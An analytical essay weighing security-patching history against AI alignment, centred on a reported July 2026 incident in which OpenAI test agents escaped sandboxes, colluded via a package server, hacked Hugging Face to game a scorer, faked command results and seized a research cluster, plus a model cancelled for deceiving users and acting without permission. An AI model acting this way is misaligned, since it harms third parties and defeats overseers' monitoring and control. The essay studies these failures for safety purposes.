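A developer that never publishes its weights can still lose control of them through theft. PromptRiskDB's *Non-decomissionability of models with open weights* quotes a catalogue of AI risks that treats leaked weights like published ones, because in both cases the developer can no longer withdraw the model. Fewer people may have a stolen copy, at least at first. But the thieves could run it without the classifiers and account checks that protect the served version, and the developer may never have tested how dangerous the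 model would be if someone retrained it.

Central control of a served model therefore depends on the security of the machines that hold its weights. Microsoft could make its servers reject the stolen signing key. An AI company whose weights were stolen could change every password and fix the security flaw the thieves used, but the stolen copy would keep working.

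## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion and harm before release

A developer can lose control of what a model does even while keeping its weights secure. A served model runs on the developer's own machines during training and testing, before any customer can use it, and it can do harm from there. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing website Hugging Face. OpenAI had never released the model that did most of the damage, so sending updates to users faster could not have prevented the attack.

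### What the agents did

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can find and exploit flaws in software. Each copy of a model worked as an agent in its own sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without direct access to the internet. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI had turned off the filters that block dangerous hacking in its products. The sandboxes could still reach an internal server that supplied software packages. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got onto the internet by exploiting previously unknown flaws in that server's software. They also used the server as a message board, although they were supposed to work separately.

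At OpenAI's request, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, investigated the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The agents were trying to cheat on the test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Some of those 198 may be impossible, and 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board came from this group. Within four hours, the agents had found a way to work out the expected answer to any task without solving it. But they had read online that the scorer also checked how an agent reached its answer. Many attacked Hugging Face to learn how to fool the scorer, and others looked for genuine solutions. OpenAI's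 version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack did not raise any agent's score.

In its technical report, OpenAI says the agents ran commands on 41 of the servers that process Hugging Face's datasets. They took passwords and keys for Hugging Face's internal systems, some internal data and four private collections of source code. They also used accounts on four other services, whose login details the owners had accidentally exposed online. Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had tampered with its public models and datasets, and OpenAI says its own customers' data was unaffected.

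### How the two companies found out

The agents first obtained data from Hugging Face's internal systems at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July. Hugging Face uses language models to sort through its security alerts, and this system flagged the intrusion. Hugging Face later reconstructed roughly 17,600 actions, the last of which took place on Monday afternoon.

Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company could tell that an autonomous AI system had carried out the intrusion, but not which model the system used, and it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

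OpenAI learned of its part in the intrusion only because the agents had also attacked OpenAI's network. On 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity there, and staff traced it to ExploitGym. While investigating, they found Hugging Face login details among the agents' files. Hugging Face confirmed on 20 July that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in, and OpenAI publicly disclosed its role the next day.

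OpenAI began stopping the test about eight and a half days after the first theft of data. Hugging Face had ended the intrusion into its own systems almost a week earlier. A victim with weaker monitoring might have remained exposed the whole time.

Even after the alert on 19 July, OpenAI took five and a half hours to begin stopping the runs. In that time, the agents read 956 stored passwords and keys and gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. They did so partly through a recently published Linux flaw that OpenAI had not yet patched on the machine concerned. AI developers also run installed software and can be late to patch it.

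Shutting down every copy of the main model took longer still. OpenAI believed by 23 July that it had stopped all work involving that family of models, but it found another version running and shut it down on 29 July. After Log4Shell, server owners also had trouble finding every vulnerable copy of Log4j, though OpenAI had to search only its own machines.

### Earlier warnings

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face.

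| Event in 2026 | Date | Time until OpenAI began stopping the test on 19 July |
|---|---|---|
| An agent left the first note for other agents, during training | 12 May | 68 days |
| Staff saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet | Late May | About 54 days |
| An alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, which they allowed to continue | 27 June | 22 days |
| Staff found that someone had taken over the package server | 5 July | 14 days |
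| Agents first took data from Hugging Face's internal systems | 11 July | 8.5 days |
| A new alert led staff to ExploitGym | 19 July | 5.5 hours |

The monitoring worked on 27 June. Responders linked the alert to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the package server as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. The mistake was deciding to go ahead after a warning, as it was when OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts.

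The 5 July response failed for a different reason, its low fix coverage. OpenAI took the package server offline, rebuilt it, blocked the routes it knew the agents had used and restarted the tests on 7 July. The deployment delay was close to nil because the company ran the server itself and could install the fixes without waiting for anyone. But within about a day of the restart, the agents had found another way onto the internet.

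The harm may have begun before the July attack. On 26 May, agents in training used strangers' exposed login details to create a page on Hugging Face, from which they ran a program that gave them access to the internet. OpenAI found no evidence connecting this to the July attack. If the May incident counts as the first harmful act, OpenAI stopped the activity nearly eight weeks after the harm began.

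The account of the missed warnings comes from OpenAI alone. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at 7 to 13 July. Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded the quality of its safeguards and response, so their findings can't confirm why staff let the June run continue.

### Safeguards that reached customers first

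Greenblatt estimates that about 5 per cent of the agents' activity came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use in a version with more safeguards. In later tests, OpenAI found that adding the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses could reduce how often a model attacked systems outside its task by more than a hundredfold. A model may therefore be most dangerous before release, when its developer has switched off protections to find out what it can do.

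Those protections might have prevented the attack, but a hundredfold drop is less reassuring when agents can share what they find. A single agent set up the July message board, and a single agent found the 14 Hugging Face logins and passed them to the others.

Since the attack, OpenAI has isolated its sandboxes more strictly and reduced their internet access. It also paused reinforcement learning on the models it was preparing for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company stopped internal work that did not meet stricter security rules, because it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had "critical" hacking abilities.

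OpenAI's main change to detection was to extend chain-of-thought monitoring, in which an automated system reads the reasoning a model writes as it works. The company now requires this monitoring whenever it trains or tests a model that has access to tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they should pause the work. If this rule had applied to the alert on 27 June, staff would have had to justify letting the run continue.

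OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learned from this attack, so they may work less well on behaviour nobody has seen before.

OpenAI has also begun testing models for alignment earlier. Its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, a model released in September, describes an evaluation that can block a model before staff use it internally. This closes part of the gap, but the agents of May and June began communicating during training, before there was a finished model to evaluate.

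Hugging Face fixed the flaws in its processing of uploaded datasets, rebuilt the affected machines and began replacing its passwords and keys. The attack came over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a staff member within minutes on any day.

### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI found faults in a model before it reached customers. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that the company had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. According to Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, the model had become worse in two ways: it was not always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done, and it pressed on with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive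 Than Predecessor'*, reports that it did worse than the previous model on two evaluations, one for each fault.

OpenAI had nothing to roll back and no pinned versions to retire. Customers kept GPT-6 Astra, released earlier that month, and lost only the improvements GPT-6.1 Astra would have brought. Those may have been considerable. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the new model was expected to be much better at working without human help.

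The model's strengths and faults may have been connected. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that the company has to balance keeping a model within its task against "avoiding laziness" when it meets an obstacle. The July agents were extremely persistent and rarely gave up on a task. The longer OpenAI let them work, the more likely they were to join the message board.

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to block releases over behavioural problems such as deception, and it did so here. It is harder to say how much harm this prevented. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* that OpenAI was right to withhold the model but had not released enough information to show how likely the model was to hurt anyone.

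OpenAI now has to correct the faults. In the same collection of comments, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford warns that a model trained to do better on the tests it failed may still have the underlying problem. The fix could then have low coverage, like a filter that blocks one jailbreak. He wants evidence that any improvement holds in situations the tests do not include. He also wants independent oversight of such decisions, which currently depend on the company.

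Cancelling a release also protects only the people who would have used the product. The model, or others built from it, can still act inside the company. Davis (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra After Safety Tests Find Deception*, cites the Journal's report that OpenAI will use the same base model for further research. If that research involves agents with access to tools, the company will have to monitor them as closely as it should have monitored the agents in July.

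### Failures that would be harder to contain

The July agents were fairly easy to catch once somebody looked. They wrote their plans in plain language and used the package server so heavily that it crashed. They also tried to conceal their cheating. Greenblatt reports that more than 7 per cent of the transcripts his team examined contained faked command results, but these were obvious trial runs, and the agents failed to alter the records that investigators relied on. They were mostly trying to deceive the automatic scorer, and only rarely people.

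A model that hid its intentions from its overseers would be harder to detect. Chain-of-thought monitoring depends on the model writing down what it is doing, and tests like those that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra depend on it misbehaving during the test. The cancellation shows that OpenAI's tests can catch deception in at least one model, but not how many faults they miss, because undetected faults don't lead to cancellations.

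Hugging Face could also repair most of the damage done in July. It could replace stolen passwords and rebuild its machines, although it could not undo the copying of its source code. If agents instead sent a model's weights to a computer outside the company, stopping the test eight days later would not recover the weights.

The problem extends beyond OpenAI. MacRumors (2026) reported that Anthropic had found Claude doing something similar. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments. One of the outside investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot and thought it might be the last such warning.

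Testing models one at a time may also miss failures that arise only in groups, a danger Baronchelli raised in connection with the attack. In July, one agent recognised that running its code on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorised, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission and continued. If OpenAI had been testing the first agent alone, it might have passed.

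## Whether the security record carries over to AI alignment

The harm a flaw does depends partly on how long people take to notice it, decide on a response and get that response to every copy, and partly on how much the fix covers. The table compares nine cases on these points. The time to decide includes any time spent writing a fix.

| Case | Time to detect | Time to decide | Time to distribute | Fix coverage | Could the maker withdraw the faulty version? |
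|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbleed, 2014 | 2 years | 6 days for OpenSSL's developers | 3% of leading HTTPS sites still vulnerable after 2 months | Complete for the leak, none for stolen keys | No |
| Exchange Online key theft, 2023 | About a month | 8 to 11 days | Almost none | Complete for the stolen key | Yes, by invalidating the key |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2023–24 | Until December 2023 | 8 months to remove the main page | Never reached existing copies | None for existing copies | No |
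| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Under 78 minutes | Within the same 78 minutes | About 10 days to repair nearly all machines | Complete | Only from machines that had not received it |
| EchoLeak, 2025 | Unknown | About 4 months | Almost none | One route, with another found a year later | Yes |
| GPT-4o's flattery, 2025 | 3 days | Up to 1 day | 1 day | Removed what the update had added | Yes |
| SharePoint servers, 2025 | Unknown | About 2 months, then 2 days for a second fix | Up to each owner | First fix incomplete | No |
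| Grok's sexualised images, 2026 | Public from the start | 8 days to the first restriction | Almost none | Low: 29 of 43 later test requests succeeded | Yes |
| Hugging Face intrusion, 2026 | 8 days from the first theft | 5.5 hours | 10 days to find the last copy | Low: agents got round an earlier fix in about a day | Yes, but not the stolen data |

These cases became public because something went wrong, so we can't use them to estimate an average for hosted services or served models. In the cases where a provider ran the software itself, distributing a fix usually took a day or less, and most of the delay came from noticing the problem or deciding how to respond. Several of the fixes that spread fastest also left other ways to cause the same problem.

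### The argument for discounting the record

An optimist could use this pattern to argue that computer security's record makes aligning AI look harder than it will be. The argument needs four premises:

1. Much of the harm in computer security comes from fixes that owners have not installed.
2. A provider can fix a served model for everyone at once.
3. The fix removes the flaw.
4. The flaw shows itself before it does irreparable harm.

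If all four are true, a flaw in a served model will usually be short-lived, while the same flaw in installed software could do harm for years. Anyone who judges the difficulty of alignment by the security record would then be counting harm that happened only because patches were installed slowly.

None of the writers below makes this whole argument, but some make parts of it. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) proposed that developers let people use powerful models through a controlled service instead of handing out copies. One of his reasons was that the developer can then improve the protections over time and withdraw an ability that turns out to be unsafe. He thought this important because a technology's effects are hard to forecast before release, and shared information cannot be taken back.

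*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) asked whether AI researchers should publish findings that criminals could use. Many researchers were borrowing their answer from computer security, where people who find a flaw tend to give the maker time to write a patch before they publish it. When OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 in 2019, it called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a security term. One of two students who rebuilt the model objected that security researchers often wait only about a month before publishing.

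Shevlane and Dafoe replied that the security norm works because a software patch is often quick to write, removes the flaw fully and spreads easily. Many misuses of AI have no such patch. In one case, criminals used a synthetic voice to impersonate a company's chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which no software update can change.

Shevlane and Dafoe therefore treat software flaws as easier to fix than AI misuse, almost the reverse of the optimist's view. Both views can be right because they concern different repairs. A provider can quickly stop its own model from imitating voices, but it cannot change how people answer the telephone, and criminals can switch to another model. Shevlane and Dafoe were also too hopeful about how easily patches spread. Many programs do update themselves, as they say, but organisations are still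 slow to patch the rest.

Even if all four premises hold, they show only that flaws will not last long once somebody finds them. Developers might still create just as many flaws and not know how to build a model without them.

### How much harm comes from uninstalled fixes

Verizon's finding that 31 per cent of breaches began with an exploited vulnerability puts a rough limit on the first premise. The other 69 per cent began in other ways, such as with a stolen password, so faster patching would not have prevented the initial entry. Some of the 31 per cent also happened before a fix existed. By this measure, fewer than a third of breaches began with a flaw that had a fix available but not installed.

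An optimist can answer that this counts only the first step of each break-in. An intruder who enters with a stolen password may then move around the network through unpatched flaws. Slow patching also seems increasingly important. CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* reports that Verizon's researchers blame the recent rise in exploitation more on organisations falling behind with patches than on attackers using AI. Uninstalled fixes probably account for a large part of the harm, but not most of it.

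The pessimists' evidence mostly concerns how hard it is to write a program without flaws. *Security Mindset* describes a years-long search for ways to make entire classes of flaw impossible. For example, one kind of memory error disappeared from web applications once programmers could no longer manage memory directly. The search found solutions that worked on a large scale for only about 80 per cent of web vulnerabilities, and *Security Mindset* expresses doubt that AI researchers would accept similar limits on their tools. The other 20 per cent can occur in a program with every update installed, so discounting the harm from late patches does not weaken this evidence.

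### Control of the update

Providers can change a served model for nearly everyone within a day, but they lose this control over any copy that leaves their machines. Shevlane describes a compromise that Microsoft researchers tried with DialoGPT, a chatbot that often produced offensive text. They published the model but left out the last piece of code needed to generate text. Users could find substitutes for this code online, so the precaution stopped only people who didn't look for them.

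Updates can also destroy the means of sending further updates. Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, an essay on artificial superintelligence (ASI), gives the example of NASA's Viking 1 Mars lander. In November 1982, engineers sent it new software to protect its ageing battery. The software overwrote the instructions for pointing the antenna, and NASA never regained contact. CrowdStrike's update similarly left computers unable to download the correction. One reader objects in the comments that more care on Earth could have prevented the Viking mistake, which is true, but it is also true of most faulty updates.

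A served model is much easier to reach than a spacecraft. The provider can switch off the machines running the model without sending it an instruction. This advantage lasts only as long as the provider controls the machines. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters, though OpenAI still stopped them. A more capable model that was trying to keep running might first attack the controls used to shut it down.

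The provider must also want to make the change. xAI could have restricted Grok on the first day, but took eight days to do so. *Security Mindset* reports from experience that the most reliable predictor of an organisation's rate of security defects was how strongly its leaders supported security, especially through incentives. One employer threatened to dismiss any developer who marked a flaw as closed without fixing it. Bonuses for managers whose teams had few defects and fixed them quickly also helped.

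Central control makes these incentives more important, because users of a served model cannot write their own fix if the provider declines to. Shevlane suggests that companies could hand some decisions about access to outside bodies, or that governments could regulate them. That might help when a provider is unwilling to act, but outside bodies can be slow too, as in Ofcom's case against X, which was still open after nine months.

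### When an instant partial fix beats a slow complete one

A complete fix that spreads slowly can do more good than an instant fix that covers only some of the ways to trigger a flaw. To compare them, count a day on which a copy is fully open as one day of exposure, and a day on which a fifth of the routes are open as a fifth of a day. Suppose that a fix has coverage e and that the number of copies still waiting for it halves every h days. The average exposure per copy over the T days after the fix comes out is then

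E = (1 − e)T + e · (h / ln 2) · (1 − 2^(−T/h))

The first term counts the routes the fix leaves open on every copy for the whole period. The second counts the routes it closes, which stay open on each copy until the fix arrives. After t days, a share 2^(−t/h) of the copies are still waiting. Summing this share from day 0 to day T gives the rest of the second term.

In Verizon's data, the median organisation needed 43 days to repair a flaw. With that as a rough half-life for unpatched copies of installed software, a complete fix leaves each copy exposed for an average of about 62 days over a year. A fix that reaches every copy instantly but covers only 80 per cent of the routes leaves the equivalent of 73 days, and would have to cover more than about 83 per cent to do better than the complete fix.

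| Coverage of the fix | Days of exposure in a year if it arrives at once | Days of exposure in a year with a 43-day half-life |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 62 |
| 90% | 37 | 92 |
| 80% | 73 | 122 |
| 50% | 183 | 213 |

Sending a given fix to everyone at once is better than waiting for owners to install it, but the benefit shrinks as the fix covers less of the problem. Instant distribution removes all the exposure when the fix is complete, about 40 per cent when it covers 80 per cent of the problem, and only about 14 per cent when it covers half.

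These inputs are illustrative. Verizon's figure measures how long organisations took to finish repairing a flaw, which is not quite the half-life of individual copies. CIS's *Security Stagflation* reports the same figure as a mean. If the average copy waited 43 days, a complete fix would leave 43 days of exposure, and an instant but partial fix would need about 88 per cent coverage to do as well.

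Some installed copies also stay unpatched for a long time, which favours central updating. Qualys found that about 9 per cent of vulnerable copies had no prospect of being fixed soon. If those copies go unfixed all year and the rest follow the 43-day half-life, a complete fix leaves each copy exposed for an average of 89 days that year. An instant fix needs only 76 per cent coverage to match that.

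Coverage is the hardest figure to obtain, since nobody can list every possible jailbreak. The formula also treats all routes alike, whereas attackers seek out the ones that still work, so it makes sense to weight exposure by attempts. If an instant fix closes 80 per cent of routes but 60 per cent of attempts use the routes left open, the weighted exposure is 219 days instead of 73.

### Whether alignment has an adversary

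In security, a defence that stops 99 per cent of attacks may soon stop hardly any, because attackers switch to the remaining 1 per cent. Some alignment researchers see this as the main reason security is a poor guide to their field. If a method of training models to have good values works 99 times in 100, the training process will not search for flaws in the method and adapt to defeat it the next time.

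Users attack finished models with jailbreaks, but some critics of the comparison argue that a jailbreak shows only that an outsider can make a model misbehave. They point out that extreme pain or hunger could make almost any person act badly, which doesn't mean that everyone has bad values. They think it matters more whether a model avoids situations that would make it misbehave when it can, as people avoid being tortured.

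If the critics are right, the exposure formula needs no correction for alignment failures. For example, a fix that removed 80 per cent of GPT-4o's flattery would leave 20 per cent of it, and nobody would be searching for the remainder.

The critics also think that machine learning is too strange for intuitions from other kinds of engineering to apply. A developer can double a model's size or swap two neighbouring layers, and it will usually still work. Swapping two steps in a cryptographic program can make it produce nonsense or destroy its protection. This is good evidence that neural networks tolerate careless changes, but weaker evidence that they tolerate changes designed to make them fail. A network that still works after random damage can nonetheless classify a picture of a cat as guacamole if someone alters the picture slightly.

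Defenders of the comparison reply that the adversary they worry about is the system that training produces. Training has no intentions, but it selects for whatever scores well and may produce a capable system with aims of its own. The developer has to choose what to reward before seeing the result, and so should first ask how that choice could go wrong. They add that today's models fail safely because they are weak, and that stronger models may not.

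The critics agree that a capable, misaligned AI would be an adversary. They think developers should avoid creating one, and that this does not require defences against every possible attack. The remaining disagreement is largely about how many ways of training a model would produce one. If only a few would, ordinary care may be enough, but if most would, a developer who has not checked for problems in advance will probably run into them.

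The agents that attacked Hugging Face provide some evidence for the defenders' view. Nobody had told them to attack anyone, and they got round OpenAI's blocks much as human attackers would have. But they were trying to cheat on a hacking test, with some safeguards off, so their behaviour does not show that training usually produces models that oppose their developers. The case of GPT-4o's flattery supports the critics, since the model did nothing to resist the rollback.

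*Security Mindset* gives another reason to learn from security, one that applies even without an adversary. Web developers stopped relying on filters to keep attackers' scripts out of their pages only after many failures. The author expects alignment researchers to see far fewer real examples of each kind of failure, so advises them to imagine failures in advance. When training software developers, the author asked them to think of at least three ways to misuse every new feature.

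This argument is weaker for common faults in served models. Hundreds of millions of people use these models, so a provider can quickly collect thousands of examples of flattery or jailbreaks. The argument is still convincing for failures that are rare, or too harmful to allow while a provider collects examples.

### Flaws that stay hidden

Fast distribution helps only after somebody has noticed the flaw. Suppose slow installation adds 62 days of exposure, as in the earlier example. If the flaw exists for four days before a complete fix is ready, central updating removes 62 of 66 days of exposure. If it exists for two years, as Heartbleed did, central updating removes 62 of 792 days, or about 8 per cent.

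Heartbleed was hard to find because nobody had tried the right request. A vulnerable server would have responded to that request in the same way whether it came from a researcher or an attacker. An AI model could be harder to test, because it might detect the test and behave well only while being tested.

If a model can recognise tests, developers could need far more of them to catch it misbehaving. Suppose a model misbehaves in one of every thousand ordinary uses. If it behaves the same way in tests, 3,000 tests have a 95 per cent chance of catching it at least once. If it recognises 99 of every 100 tests and behaves well in those, only about 30 of the 3,000 can reveal the misbehaviour, and the chance falls to 3 per cent. The developer would need 300,000 tests to get back to 95 per cent. If the model recognises every test and behaves well in all of them, more tests will not reveal the misbehaviour.

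In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, Yudkowsky argues that many problems will not appear until models are dangerously capable. One of these is models pretending to be aligned. He reasons that if this problem arises about midway through the sequence of alignment problems, around half of those in superintelligent AI will first appear after models have started pretending. He offers the midpoint only as a guess for someone who knows nothing else, so the estimate of half is weak. He also expects some problems to return at higher levels of ability after a first patch has suppressed them, which would mean the patch had covered only a small part of the problem from the start.

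Sam Marks, an alignment researcher quoted in the comments on *Irretrievability*, is more hopeful. He thinks models may try to deceive people before they can do it competently, "giving us some chances to iterate". Events in 2026 fit his prediction so far, though this evidence would not include successful deception. The agents that attacked Hugging Face faked command results in ways investigators easily spotted, and OpenAI caught dishonesty in GPT-6.1 Astra in tests before its release.

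Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model is doing from the numbers inside it, which may let them detect a hidden flaw before the model misbehaves. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay places much of their remaining hope in this research, because it could reveal a dangerous model early enough that the result is an ordinary failure rather than a disaster. Shevlane suggested that developers could let academics run such examinations remotely on a private model. Outsiders could then look for hidden flaws while the developer kept the ability to withdraw the model.

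### Getting it right the first time

Some harms cannot be repaired even if someone notices the flaw immediately. Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that alignment has to work on the "first critical try", the first time anyone runs an AI that could kill everyone and would if it were misaligned. Developers can learn from weaker models before then, but if this attempt fails, nobody will be left to install a fix.

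*Irretrievability* explains why Yudkowsky thinks lessons from weaker models may not be enough. NASA lost contact with its Mars Observer after eleven months of flight, three days before it was due to enter orbit. Investigators' best guess was that fuel vapours had leaked, built up in the pipes and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA understood the physics and had flown earlier probes, but no test on Earth had reproduced eleven months in space. Yudkowsky thinks that AI developers understand their models far less well, and that the change from a safe test to a lethal situation is far greater for them. He compares relying on safe tests to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether they can be trusted with a billion.

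Carlsmith (2024), in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, agrees that people can't learn from a disaster that kills them all. But he points out that they can learn from smaller failures, such as by catching an AI that tries and fails to seize power. People also get some complicated things right the first time, such as the moon landing, by practising in similar conditions where less is at stake. He adds that one form of the critical try may be avoidable, because if power stays spread widely enough, no single AI will ever be in a position to take over on its own.

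Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher quoted in the comments, likewise expects to learn a lot from trial and error. Several commenters concluded that both sides think experiments with weaker models teach something, but disagree about whether it will be enough. Historical analogies can't settle this, since Mars Observer failed and the moon landing succeeded.

Another commenter describes a system as uncontrollable when it goes off course faster than its controllers can correct it. By this definition, central updating has an advantage over installed software because it makes correction faster. This speed does not help if the controllers cannot see that the system is off course or have lost the means to correct it.

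The security record may understate how hard alignment is when harm is irreversible. Programmers have had decades to learn from mistakes, and they could recover from most of them. After Heartbleed, website owners could install the fix, replace their keys and keep operating. If software still has many flaws after repeated attempts, a problem that allows only one attempt could be harder, however quickly the provider can send an update. The optimist's argument is much stronger for failures like GPT-4o's flattery, where the provider can try again the following week.

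### Failures that happen together

Central updating also means that many people use the same version of a model, so one fault may affect them all at once. Suppose ten hospitals each use a different AI system, and each system has a 1 per cent chance of failing each day. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail on the same day is 0.01^10, or one in a hundred billion billion. If the hospitals share one model and the fault is in the model, the chance is one in a hundred. Each hospital loses its system equally often in both cases, but when only one fails, the others can take its patients.

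In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, published on Schneier on Security, the security specialist Bruce Schneier expects AI to write many programs for a single person or task, and he thinks this variety will help defenders. An attacker can exploit a flaw in widely used software against many targets, but a flaw in a program with one user is worth much less. Using the same served model for many tasks gives up some of that variety. Even if AI wrote a different program for every customer, one successful prompt injection might work against all the assistants built on the same model.

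Carlsmith considers a more extreme danger, in which many AI systems seek power within a short period without having agreed to beforehand. He suggests that a war or natural disaster might give them all an opportunity at once, or that one system's attempt might prompt others to join in. Copies of the same model could be especially likely to act together, since their identical weights would tend to make them respond to the same event in the same way. If two systems escape control six months apart, people may have dealt with the first before the second acts, but they may not have time if the escapes are only days apart.

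An optimist can reply that a fault affecting everyone is easier to notice, and that the provider can also repair it for everyone. Microsoft ended the attack on Exchange Online without any customer having to install anything. This is reassuring when harm builds up slowly, but less reassuring for a model that controls payments or machinery, because simultaneous errors could do great damage before anyone can respond.

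Releasing a model in stages reduces the danger but can miss a fault that appears only later, as happened with CrowdStrike's Falcon. Customers can protect themselves somewhat by keeping a second provider's model ready. An older version of the same model would also work, but only if it does not share the fault, and it may have flaws that the newer version fixed.
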